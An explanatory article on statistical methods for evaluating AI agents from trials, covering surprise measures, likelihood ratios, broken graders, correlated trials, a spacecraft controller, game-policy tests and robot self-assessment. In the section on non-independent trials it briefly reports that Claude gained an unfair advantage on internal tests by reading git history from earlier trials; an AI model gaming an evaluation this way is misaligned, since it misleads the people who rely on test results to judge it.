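# Statistical inference from trials of AI agents in their environments

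## Agents, environments, trials and the measures of surprise

An AI agent is a system that observes its environment and acts on it over several steps, such as a driverless car or a program that books flights through an airline's database. Developers, regulators and customers want to know how well such systems work, and they mostly find out by running them and counting what happens. The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so a tally of successes is only a sample, from which the evaluator has to infer how well the agent performs in general. Statisticians have long made such inferences about coins, drugs and weather forecasts. Most of their tools also work for agents, but a few of their assumptions fit agents poorly.

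The environment is everything the agent acts on, including tools, task files, any simulator, and the grader, which is the program or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. A trial is one run of an agent in an environment, from start to a recorded outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, illustrates "outcome" with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The guide also counts the harness (the software that passes inputs to the AI model and carries out its tool calls) as part of the agent, so the same model in a new harness is a different agent.

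A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) separates the observable history, which is all a policy can use, from the system trajectory, which is what an evaluator usually cares about. For example, a delivery robot's policy cannot respond to a pothole the robot cannot see, but the evaluator still counts the broken axle if the robot hits it.

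### From a policy and an environment to a success count

At each step the policy gives every possible action a probability, and the environment then gives every possible next observation a probability. Multiply all of these together and the result is the probability of the whole trajectory. In the notation of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), with π for the policy, μ for the environment, and h for everything that has happened before step t:

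$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

This follows from applying the rule for conditional probabilities twice per step. Roboticists often also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). Under this assumption, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) writes the product with states in place of the history, times a factor for the starting state.

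Take a coding agent that has to fix a bug, and suppose only one choice matters: whether it reads the error log before it edits the code. It reads the log with probability 0.8. The environment's part is how the tests come out, which varies because the bugs vary. After a look at the log the edit passes with probability 0.95, and without one with probability 0.70. That makes four trajectories:

- read the log and pass: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
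- read the log and fail: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- skip the log and pass: 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14
- skip the log and fail: 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06

The two successful ones add up to 0.90. An agent that never reads the log succeeds 70% of the time in the same environment.

An evaluator who has the full trajectories can study the policy and the environment separately. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) uses the product form to learn about an unknown environment. The policy's factors do not depend on the environment, so they drop out of the inference. Similarly, the environment's factors cancel when an evaluator compares two policies in the same environment. Twenty trials in which the agent never opened the log would all but rule out the first policy, which produces such a run about once in a hundred trillion batches. An evaluator who has only passes and failures cannot separate policy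 from environment, because the success rate is a sum over trajectories and every term depends on both. A rate of 0.90 could equally well come from a careless agent on easy bugs.

From one trial to many is a short step. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, fix the agent, harness, environment and grader, and write ρ for the probability that a trajectory on a given task ends in success. Each trial is then a toss of a coin with bias ρ. If the trials are independent, the number of successes k in N trials follows the binomial distribution:

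$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k}\,\rho^{k}(1-\rho)^{N-k}$$

The same formula holds when every trial draws a fresh task at random, with ρ as the average success rate over tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, an agent's success rate is 0.2 on the first task and 0.8 on the second. The first task is drawn three times in four, so the overall success rate is 0.35.

### Fourteen successes in twenty trials

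Suppose a developer claims that the coding agent succeeds 90% of the time. An evaluator runs 20 trials, each on a new bug, and counts 14 successes instead of the 18 she would expect from the claim. She wants to know how surprising so few successes would be if the claim were true.

The usual first tool is the p-value, the probability under a stated model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Lower scores are more extreme when testing a claim of competence, so she adds the probabilities of 14, 13, 12 and so on, and gets 0.011. If the claim were true, about one batch in ninety would go at least this badly. It is a mistake to read this as a 1.1% chance that the claim is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this error and related ones widespread, even among people with advanced statistical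 training.

Why not just use the probability of the observed outcome, 0.0089? Because anything that happens is improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. The chance of picking up thirteen spades at bridge is one in 635,013,559,600, according to Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935), and every other hand has exactly the same chance. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed an index in 1948 to separate the rare from the surprising. He took the average probability that a model gives to whatever happens, and divided it by the probability of what did happen:

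$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{p_i}$$

*A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) gives two examples. If N outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 for each of them, so even when N is large and every outcome is rare, none is surprising. For the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, the index is about 1 for two legs and very large for any other number. Weaver tried to work out the sum needed for the binomial distribution but gave up, calling it "a dreadfully sticky mess". A computer can now calculate it immediately, and the index for 14 successes in 20 trials is 24 under the claim of a 90% success rate.

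A hand of thirteen spades is not surprising at all by Weaver's measure. Bridge players would reasonably disagree, because a stacked deck is far more likely to yield thirteen spades than a particular nondescript hand. But this reasoning depends on a second model, the stacked deck, and Weaver's index uses only the model of a fair deal.

J.D.F. Habbema, writing on medical diagnosis in 1976, instead defined a set of surprising observations, as Laskey (2013) describes in *Conflict and Surprise*. Each observation in the set is less probable than every observation outside it, and their total probability is below a chosen threshold. For the 90% claim and a threshold of 5%, the set runs from 0 to 15 successes. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses the same idea to calculate a number, the total probability of all outcomes less probable than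 the one observed, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. From here on, "surprise index" means this number, which ranges from 0 (most surprising) to 1. In the paper's simulation, a delivery robot compared the craters and dust in view with those on its map, and reassessed its chances of arriving whenever the index fell below 0.05.

For 14 out of 20 the surprise index is 0.002, against a p-value of 0.011. The gap has a dull cause. The p-value includes the probability of the observed outcome and the index leaves it out. With only 21 possible counts that makes a factor of nearly five, so nobody should hold the index to a cut-off meant for p-values. (At a threshold of 1%, in fact, Habbema's set stops at 13, and the result does not count as surprising.)

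Surprisal is minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability, measured in bits when the base is 2. Fourteen successes have a surprisal of 6.8 bits under the claim. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) applies the same logarithm to the p-value, because people have better intuitions about coin tosses than about small decimals. A p-value of 0.011 becomes 6.5 bits, a little more surprising than six heads in a row from a fair coin. The conventional cut-off of 0.05 looks much less impressive as 4.3 bits, which is only a little more surprising than four heads in a row.

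### Bringing in a rival

All of the measures so far involve one model. They can show that the model fits poorly, but not what would fit better. To learn that, the evaluator has to compare the model with a rival, such as the agent that never reads the log. That agent succeeds 70% of the time, so it would produce exactly 14 successes with probability 0.192, compared with 0.0089 under the claim. The result was therefore about 22 times more probable under the rival than under the claim, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

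A practical advantage of the likelihood ratio is that it stays the same whether the evaluator records the exact order of passes and failures or only the count. Recording the order raises the surprisal under the claim from 6.8 bits to 22 bits, and Weaver's index from 24 to about 83,000, though she learns nothing new about the success rate. The likelihood ratio is 22 in both cases, because the probability of the count is 38,760 times the probability of a single order under either hypothesis, and that factor cancels.

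It also comes with a guarantee. Laskey proves that if a model is true, a rival chosen before the evaluator sees the data beats it by more than a factor of 2<sup>K</sup> with probability below 2<sup>−K</sup>. So if the 90% claim is true, the probability that such a rival beats it by more than 16 to 1 is below one in sixteen. The guarantee doesn't cover rivals made up after seeing the data. A worthless "model" on which exactly this sequence of passes and failures was bound to happen beats the 90% claim by a factor of more than four million.

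The conclusion an evaluator should draw from the ratio depends on how probable she thought each claim was before the trials. If she thought the 90% claim nine times as probable as the 70% one, a ratio of 22 leaves her at about 2.4 to 1 for the 70% agent. Often the rival hypothesis covers a range of rates instead of a single one. The Bayes factor then uses the average probability of the result over all the rates in that range, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible under the rival hypothesis, the average is 1/21, or 0.048, and the Bayes factor against the 90% claim is only 5.4. This is lower than 22 because the range includes rates that would have made 14 successes very unlikely.

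*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) sorts measures of surprise by how much of the observer's belief they use. Some need only the observer's best guess, such as 18 successes expected when 14 were seen. Others, such as Bayesian surprise, need the whole distribution of belief. These measures can disagree. For example, an evaluator with no opinion about the success rate should learn a lot from a result she had no reason to consider improbable.

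### The environment is under test too

The models above assume that the environment works correctly. In a third model, the agent succeeds 90% of the time when success is possible, but one trial in five is impossible, perhaps because the grader rejects correct answers. The overall success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability of exactly 14 successes is 0.188, almost the same as the 0.192 for the 70% agent.

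| | 90% agent, as claimed | 70% agent | 90% agent, one trial in five impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly 14 | 0.0089 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| p-value (14 or fewer) | 0.011 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Surprise index | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Surprisal | 6.8 bits | 2.4 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Weaver's index | 24 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood ratio against the claim | 1 | 22 | 21 |

No measure in the table gives the evaluator good reason to blame the agent rather than the environment. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, including those about how researchers ran the study, and that a small one doesn't indicate which assumption failed. The test of the 90% claim therefore also tested whether the grader worked, the tasks were solvable and the trials were independent.

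This is a real concern with AI agents. When Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 first attempted the benchmark CORE-Bench, it scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found vague task descriptions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the fixes changed the environment and the new harness changed the agent, the two scores don't show how much the grader lowered the first one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many trials.

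More trials of the same sort will hardly help, because rates of 0.70 and 0.72 are close. Rerunning the agent on the six bugs it failed to fix will help. If the agent has a 70% chance of fixing each bug, it should fix about four of them the second time. If some tasks are impossible in every trial, the expected number is between one and two. The evaluator could also test the environment without an agent by writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes, as Anthropic recommends.

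### When trials are not independent

Trials are independent when the result of one leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. The binomial formula assumes independence, but trials of agents can violate this assumption. Anthropic describes leftover files and exhausted memory that make several trials fail together. It also found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation between robot trials.

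Repeated runs of one task are the most common case. Milletarì and Kundu assume that runs are independent once the task, and with it ρ, is fixed. But when runs from several tasks are pooled, those from the same task resemble each other. In the extreme case, the 20 trials are ten tasks run twice each, and both runs always agree. Then 14 out of 20 is equivalent to 7 out of 10, and the p-value under the 90% claim rises from 0.011 to 0.07. Real cases are milder. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran AI models on fifteen tasks, five times each, and computed its intervals by resampling whole tasks. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treat each attempt as separate. At that ratio, 75 attempts give roughly as much information as 33 independent ones.

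Dependence can also have the opposite effect. If exactly four of the 20 bugs are impossible, rather than each bug having a one-in-five chance of being impossible, the probability of 14 successes is 0.275, which is higher than any single success rate can produce.

An evaluator can look for faults like these with a posterior predictive check, which doesn't require a fully specified rival model. She fits her model to the data, simulates many new batches from the fitted model, and checks whether some feature of the real batch would be unusual among them. The order of successes and failures is a better feature to check than the success count, because she has just fitted the success rate to that count. If 20 trials include six failures, only 15 of the 38,760 possible orders put all six in a row, which has a probability of 0.0004 whatever the success rate is. If she sees such a run, a full disk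 is a better guess than a weak agent as an explanation for the failures.

Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, ran a similar check with the model's probabilities held fixed. They simulated 1,000 doctors taking a test of medical skill, then compared the scores of deliberately faulty models of that skill with the scores from batches simulated from those same models. On one measure, the score of a model that lacked an entire ability fell clearly outside its simulated range. The correct model's score also fell outside its range, but only slightly and only in the larger samples.

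### When the result fits

Suppose the agent succeeds in 17 of the 20 trials. The p-value under the 90% claim is 0.32, which is too large to reject the claim, but the result doesn't confirm it either. An 80% agent yields exactly 17 successes with probability 0.205 and a 90% agent with probability 0.190, so the result slightly favours the lower rate. Even a 70% agent gets 17 or more successes about one time in nine.

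Conlon and colleagues write that a large p-value, or a large surprise index, is strong evidence that an observation came from the model. Greenland and colleagues rightly list this inference as a common misreading, because the same data would be unremarkable under many other models too. Rafi and Greenland go further and treat their bits only as information against a hypothesis, so the bits can help refute a claim that an agent is competent but can't help confirm it.

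How much a failure to reject the claim tells an evaluator depends on the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the claim when a particular alternative is true. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance to reject a claimed 90% success rate if the agent succeeds 15 times or fewer in 20 trials. This rule would wrongly reject a true claim 4.3% of the time. Its power is 76% against an agent with a 70% success rate but only 37% against one with an 80% rate, so an agent that fails twice as often as its developer claims would usually pass. Raising the power against the 80% agent to 80% takes about 70 trials, by the usual normal approximation.

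Comparing two agents takes more trials, since both rates are unknown. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7, with 80% power at the 5% level, requires about 356 independent trials for each policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave the success rate uncertain, with a 95% interval that extends down to 83.2%.

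## A spacecraft controller and simulated game players: does one model fit?

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what happened in a trial. A spacecraft sends back a long series of position readings, and a player in a repeated game leaves a list of moves. An evaluator whose model gives a probability to the whole record can check the model against a single run, without a rival model. Researchers have tried this on a spacecraft controller and on the players of simple games.

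### Keeping a spacecraft on a halo orbit

A halo orbit is a loop around a libration point, a place where the gravity of two large bodies lets a small craft keep pace with them. The James Webb Space Telescope follows one around a point in line with the Sun and the Earth. Such orbits are highly unstable, and a spacecraft needs several corrective manoeuvres per orbit to stay on one, according to *Contingency-Aware Station-Keeping Control of Halo Orbits* (2024).

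Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, examined a policy that makes these corrections in simulation. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Fifteen times per orbit, it receives a noisy measurement of the spacecraft's position and velocity and commands a change of velocity. A high reward in training indicates that the policy learned its task, but not whether a thruster has just misfired. The researchers wanted a number that an operator could calculate in flight, so they chose the surprise index, the total probability of all records less probable than the one observed.

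For most models this is hopeless to calculate exactly, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Gaussian (bell-curve) measurements are an exception. Put all the readings so far into one long list y of d numbers, and suppose that the model predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the expected spread of each number and the correlations between them. The probability density of y then depends only on

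$$\varepsilon = (y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the readings lie from their predicted values in units of the expected spread. (Ratheesh and colleagues define the distance as half of ε, which ranks the records in the same order.) For a single number, ε is the squared number of standard deviations. The density is proportional to e<sup>−ε/2</sup>, so a record is less probable than the observed one exactly when its ε is larger. If the model is right, ε is also a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables, and such a sum follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Writing F for the cumulative probability of that distribution gives

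$$\text{surprise index} = P(\chi^2_d > \varepsilon_{\text{obs}}) = 1 - F_{\chi^2_d}(\varepsilon_{\text{obs}})$$

A single reading two standard deviations from its predicted value has an index of 0.046. For a position on a map, where d is 2, the formula reduces to e<sup>−ε/2</sup>, and a reading three standard deviations away has an index of 0.011. In the researchers' simulations of satellite positioning for a stationary platform, the formula agreed well with a brute-force calculation over a grid of possible readings.

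Here the index is the p-value from a chi-square test of the model, although Ratheesh and colleagues count it as an advantage that the index, unlike a p-value, can be interpreted without a hypothesis test. For the coding agent, the two measures differed only by the probability of the observed count. The corresponding probability for a continuous measurement is zero, so here they are equal. The index's advantage over a log-likelihood is that it stays between 0 and 1 however many readings there are.

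### Thirteen points for a curved path

The formula requires μ and Σ for the whole flight. If the equations of motion were linear, matrix multiplication would carry the uncertainty about the starting state forward to every later time. But near a halo orbit the equations are strongly nonlinear, so a linear approximation is inaccurate.

The researchers used sigma points instead. Position and velocity together take six numbers, so the method picks 13 starting states, two for each number and one at the centre, and runs each through the full nonlinear equations. The weighted average of the 13 results at a given time is the predicted mean, and their spread is the predicted covariance. Comparing the same points at two times gives the correlation between measurements at those times.

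A simple example shows what sigma points improve. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the dynamics square it. The straight-line approximation at 0 is flat, so it predicts a result of 0 with no uncertainty. Three sigma points, at 0 and ±√3 with weights 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, give the exact mean of 1 and variance of 2. But x² can never be negative, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance puts 24% of its probability below zero. Sigma points therefore improve the mean and spread, but the shape of the distribution is still assumed. Since the chi-square tail depends on that shape, the spacecraft's index is an approximation, and it probably gets worse the longer the dynamics have distorted the distribution.

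### Half a point is the right score

In one set of simulations, the spacecraft followed its reference orbit exactly and only the sensor noise varied. The true noise covariance was 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the assumed one, with 100 runs at each setting. The mean index stayed near 0.5 when the assumption was correct. It quickly rose to 1 when the sensor was better than assumed, and fell to 0 when the sensor was worse.

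The index averages 0.5 for a correct model because, if ε follows the chi-square distribution, the probability of exceeding the observed value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a wrong sensor model, the index departs rapidly from 0.5 because it covers every measurement since the start, so the effect of the error accumulates. The table below gives the index at the average value of ε, in the simplified case where sensor noise is the only source of scatter and each measurement has six numbers.

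| True noise variance | Index after 1 measurement | Index after 10 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what the model assumes | 0.81 | 0.9996 |
| As the model assumes | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Double what the model assumes | 0.06 | 0.000007 |

An index near 1 is a poor guide to whether the model is right. Ratheesh and colleagues read it as a sign that the results are not surprising, which is true by definition, but a correct model gives an index above 0.95 only 5% of the time, as often as one below 0.05. Suppose a student reports that she tossed a coin 100 times a day for 20 days and got exactly 50 heads every day. Nobody would believe her, yet the surprise index of her record is practically 1, because 50 is the most probable count on any day and so no record of daily counts is more probable than hers.

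If a sensor is less noisy than its specification, a model that assumes the specified noise can hide a fault. Suppose the model assumes twice the sensor's true noise variance. A fault that doubles the true variance then brings ε back to its normal level and the index back to around 0.5. An alarm on this index should therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and a long period near 1 is a reason to lower the noise variance the model assumes.

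### The policy, or something else

The researchers then had the learned policy control the spacecraft in 100 simulations with starting states spread as widely as in its training, 100 with three times that covariance and 100 with five times. In every set the spacecraft kept to the reference orbit for more than two-thirds of a period, with a mean index of about 0.5 during that time. The index dropped once the trajectories began to diverge, which happened earlier when the starting states were more spread out. Some runs left the orbit even under the training conditions, and the paper plots two of them separately. In one, the index stayed above 0.8 for most of the orbit and then fell sharply as the spacecraft left the path near the end, while in the other the spacecraft left much earlier.

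A low index doesn't necessarily mean the policy is at fault. In the sensor simulations, the index fell to 0 while the spacecraft was exactly on course. An operator who has only the index can't tell whether the cause is a drifting spacecraft, a noisy sensor, a weak thruster or an error in the equations of motion, because μ and Σ combine assumptions about all of these. The researchers knew the cause in each case only because they had introduced it.

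The individual readings can help an operator tell sensor noise from a drifting spacecraft. Noise scatters the readings on both sides of the prediction, whereas drift pushes them further and further to one side. The operator should check for these patterns before settling on a cause, because ε adds up the squared deviations and so doesn't show their direction or order.

Adding up all the measurements also makes the index slow to respond to a recent change. Suppose the noise variance doubles for only the last 10 of 100 measurements. Those 10 alone would typically give an index of 0.000007, but the index for all 100 falls only to about 0.045, because the 90 normal measurements dilute them. An index computed over a window of recent measurements would respond faster. Ratheesh and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable on long flights because it inverts a covariance matrix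 over all the measurements, and a window would ease that problem too.

### Is a player following a given policy?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, tackled the same kind of question for games. Two players choose actions at the same moment, over and over, and each can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. Player 1 has a hypothesis about player 2's policy. The paper's example has three actions and five steps:

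| Step | Player 2's action | Hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 |

Should player 1 give up the hypothesis? Everything that has happened is possible under it. Player 1 can't measure a success rate over repeated trials, because the probabilities change at every step. The whole sequence has a probability of only 0.00048, but any long sequence is improbable.

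A common alternative is to keep a list of candidate policies and update the probability of each with Bayes' rule. This ranks the candidates without testing whether any of them is right. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that all of the probability can end up on one candidate that is still almost arbitrarily wrong, because a candidate only has to give the observed actions a nonzero probability.

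For five steps, the surprise index can be computed by listing every sequence, since only 162 are possible with the probabilities in the table held fixed. Those less probable than the observed one have a total probability of 0.0024, or 0.006 if the observed sequence and its ties are included, so Player 2 is probably not following the policy. Listing soon becomes impractical, since 20 actions and ten steps give about ten trillion sequences. The index can also mislead, because a player who always took the most probable action would have an index close to 1 in a long game without following the policy.

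### How the test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the counting with simulation. At each step their algorithm draws an action from the hypothesised policy, given the real history, and so builds up an imaginary sequence beside the real one. Score functions rate how well each sequence fits the hypothesis. The test statistic is the difference between the ratings, averaged over the game so far:

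$$T = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\left[z_k(\mathbf{a}^{\tau}) - z_k(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\tau})\right]$$

Here **a**<sup>τ</sup> is the real sequence up to step τ, **â**<sup>τ</sup> the imaginary one, z<sub>k</sub> a score function and w<sub>k</sub> its weight, which is normally 1/K. The paper uses three scores:

- z<sub>1</sub> divides the hypothesised probability of the action taken by that of the most probable action, and averages this over the steps.
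- z<sub>2</sub> is one minus the average gap between the probability of the action taken and the probability of an action drawn from the policy.
- z<sub>3</sub> is the overlap between the frequencies of the player's actions and the average hypothesised probabilities.

In the five-step example, z<sub>1</sub> is 0.47, below the 0.81 that a player following the policy would average. But z<sub>3</sub> is 0.82, which is ordinary for such a short game. Combining scores helps because they fail in different cases. If the hypothesis makes all actions equally probable at every step, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> equal 1 whatever the player does, and only z<sub>3</sub> can reveal that the player has a favourite action.

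To find out how much T varies when the hypothesis is true, the algorithm draws N more imaginary sequences and compares each with the first imaginary one. The fluctuations of T approach a normal distribution in a long game, but early on they can be very lopsided. The algorithm therefore fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter for lopsidedness, and refits it as the game proceeds.

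The test calculates its p-value by dividing the height of the fitted curve at the observed T by the height at the peak. This ratio gets smaller on both sides of the peak, so the test can also reject a player who matches the hypothesis too well, which the surprise index can't do when used with only a lower limit. However, the ratio is not a true tail probability. On a normal curve, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.0024, so the test needs stronger evidence to reject than its nominal 1% level implies.

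*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) extends the test to a player who is undecided between several policies. The average of these policies, weighted by the player's current beliefs, is itself a policy, so the same test applies.

### Ten thousand moves, and some branches nobody saw

One type of player, called "random", used a new set of random probabilities at every step and ignored the other players. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 games of 10,000 steps for each of 2, 10 and 20 actions, and gave player 1 a correct hypothesis in half of the games. Accuracy, the percentage of steps at which the test made the right decision, was often close to 100% and generally no lower with 20 actions than with 2. Fifty imaginary sequences were enough, and even ten gave an average accuracy of 90%.

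The exception was z<sub>3</sub>, which was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses when used alone. Random probabilities average out to equal frequencies over a long game, so any two random players eventually look the same on this score. Adding z<sub>1</sub> solved the problem. Adding only z<sub>2</sub> also worked eventually, but the test needed far more evidence when there were many actions.

These accuracies overstate what to expect with less data. A test that took 100 steps to reject a wrong hypothesis, and rejected it at every step afterwards, would be 99% accurate over 10,000 steps but would never reject it in a game of 50 steps.

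The results were worse for players who respond to each other. The experiments used 78 games with two actions per player, and drew policies from three families: leader-follower-trigger agents, decision trees and neural networks. The test was generally good at keeping correct hypotheses but inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones, whatever scores it used. Wrong hypotheses could survive because the test is passive and uses only the moves the players happen to make. A decision tree chooses its action based on the other player's past moves, which may lead down only a few of its branches in any one game. For example, a player who cooperates until betrayed and one who cooperates regardless will always make identical moves against an opponent who never betrays anyone, so no statistic calculated from those moves can separate them.

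When player 1 chose its moves at random, it reached more of the branches, and accuracy improved significantly, most of all for decision trees. Accuracy remained relatively low for neural networks. Random moves may be a poor way to probe networks, and some pairs of networks had almost the same action probabilities. If two policies differ by one percentage point in the probability of an action that each takes about half the time, telling them apart with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 20,000 moves, twice as many as these games contained.

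Missing a branch is a more serious failure than confusing two similar policies, because the unseen branch could contain anything. Policies that differ by a percentage point in every situation will usually earn nearly the same payoffs, so a player who confuses them loses little. The test checks whether the hypothesis is *exactly* right, which is more than most evaluators need to know.

### Surprise as a trigger

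An agent that discovers mid-task that its model is wrong still has to act. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that a player who keeps rejecting a hypothesis could construct another, or fall back on the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. For a robot, the useful response may be to recalculate its chances of success.

Conlon and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that, before setting out, ran the whole task in a world model, stored the predicted distribution of each quantity it would monitor, and calculated its confidence of success. On the way, it calculated a surprise index for each quantity. If the lowest index fell below the threshold, the robot simulated the rest of the task again from its current position and could choose a different destination.

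The simulation included 100 deliveries per condition. While the map stayed accurate, a robot that reassessed its chances did no better than one that assessed them only once, at the start. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the reassessing robot made significantly more deliveries. In a separate experiment, obstacles sometimes vanished unexpectedly, making the task easier, and the robot's confidence went up.

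There are too many assumptions to check each one directly, a point that *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) makes about agents that carry out complex real-world tasks. That paper describes the self-assessment framework behind both this work and the spacecraft study. Watching predictions helps because a single prediction tests many assumptions at once.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, moved the method to a real wheeled robot. They calculated an index for each of its three position coordinates every second, and took the lowest. The rough ground was sandbags for the real robot, and for the simulated one an area that halved its speed and made its motion erratic. The mean over 20 runs per condition was:

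| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle in the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The researchers predicted the ordering correctly, but the values in the top row are too high. They interpret values near 1 as close agreement between model and reality. If the predicted distributions had been right, the index for each coordinate would have averaged 0.5. The lowest of the three would have averaged at most 0.5, and 0.25 if the coordinates were independent. The world model must have predicted far more variation than the robot showed.

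Some of this slack was deliberate, at least in another of their experiments, where they set a minimum of 1 metre on the predicted spread in case the model underestimated it. With that minimum, the index falls below 0.05 only when the robot is almost 2 metres from its predicted position, on a course of 4 metres by 10. A narrower predicted spread would reveal trouble sooner but raise more false alarms. Even a perfect model of three independent coordinates would have at least one index below 0.05 at 14% of checks.

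A check took 0.003 seconds on average, but a reassessment took 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times, so false alarms waste a lot of computing time. Across seven thresholds from 0 to 1, raising the threshold made the robot's confidence more accurate but used more computing time. The researchers suggest a sensitive threshold for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a robot that delivers food in San Francisco. In a demonstration, they used a threshold of 0.05 and the paper's first author supervised. When a box blocked the path, the robot reported "very bad confidence". He drove it around the box by remote control, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished the course by itself. It did this in ten runs, which shows that the parts work together, though an author who knows the system is not a typical supervisor.

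*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system intervenes only when an event is both surprising and likely to do serious harm. If the event is surprising but harmless, the system only monitors it. The robot's reassessment similarly checks whether the surprise affects the outcome. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) proposes that a system measure how much new observations add to what it has learned, and respond by changing how it gathers data.

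The weak point of the robot's reassessment is that it runs in the same world model whose predictions have just failed. It works well for a box that the camera can see, because the robot first adds the box to the model. In the simulated runs with unexpected rough ground, the robot could not sense the ground, so a reassessment would have counted the time already lost but simulated the rest of the drive as if the ground were smooth.

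## Two agents with the same test record: telling them apart by changing the environment

Suppose two agents have cooperated in every round of a repeated game, but one would stop if betrayed and the other would continue. An evaluator who controls the opponent can tell them apart by betraying each of them once. The same approach works on many other agents with matching test records. The evaluator looks for a change to the environment that should make the agents behave differently, makes that change, and runs them again.

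In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) changed the environment to tell apart small simulated agents with the same test record. The agents had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning.

### The pill and the floor

In one experiment, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right at the top, where it gets a reward if it reaches a pill at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand. In ordinary mazes, the floor always indicates which side the pill is on. The researchers trained one agent only on ordinary mazes and another on all four combinations of floor and side. After training, both agents went to the pill in nearly every ordinary maze.

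A causal model specifies which variables affect which. Here the design of the maze fixes both the side of the pill (R) and the floor (F), and the agent's turn (T) could depend on either. In one model, R affects T, so the agent goes to the pill wherever it is. In the other, F affects T, so the agent chooses a side based on the floor and ignores the pill. Under both models the agent succeeds in every ordinary maze, so each ordinary run has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them would not change the evaluator's odds between the two models.

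The researchers broke the link between pill and floor by picking an ordinary maze at random, then deciding at random whether to move the pill to the other side. They also tried changing the floor at random. The table gives the probability of a left turn. "Left-hand floor" means the floor that goes with a left-hand pill in ordinary mazes.

| | Pill-follower, in theory | Agent trained on all four mazes | Floor-follower, in theory | Agent trained on ordinary mazes |
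|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill happens to be on the left | 1 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.996 |
| The evaluator puts the pill on the left | 1 | 0.996 | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| The evaluator lays the left-hand floor | 0.5 | 0.515 | 1 | 0.996 |

(The paper's text pairs sand with the left side, while its table of results pairs grass with it. The slip doesn't affect the comparison.)

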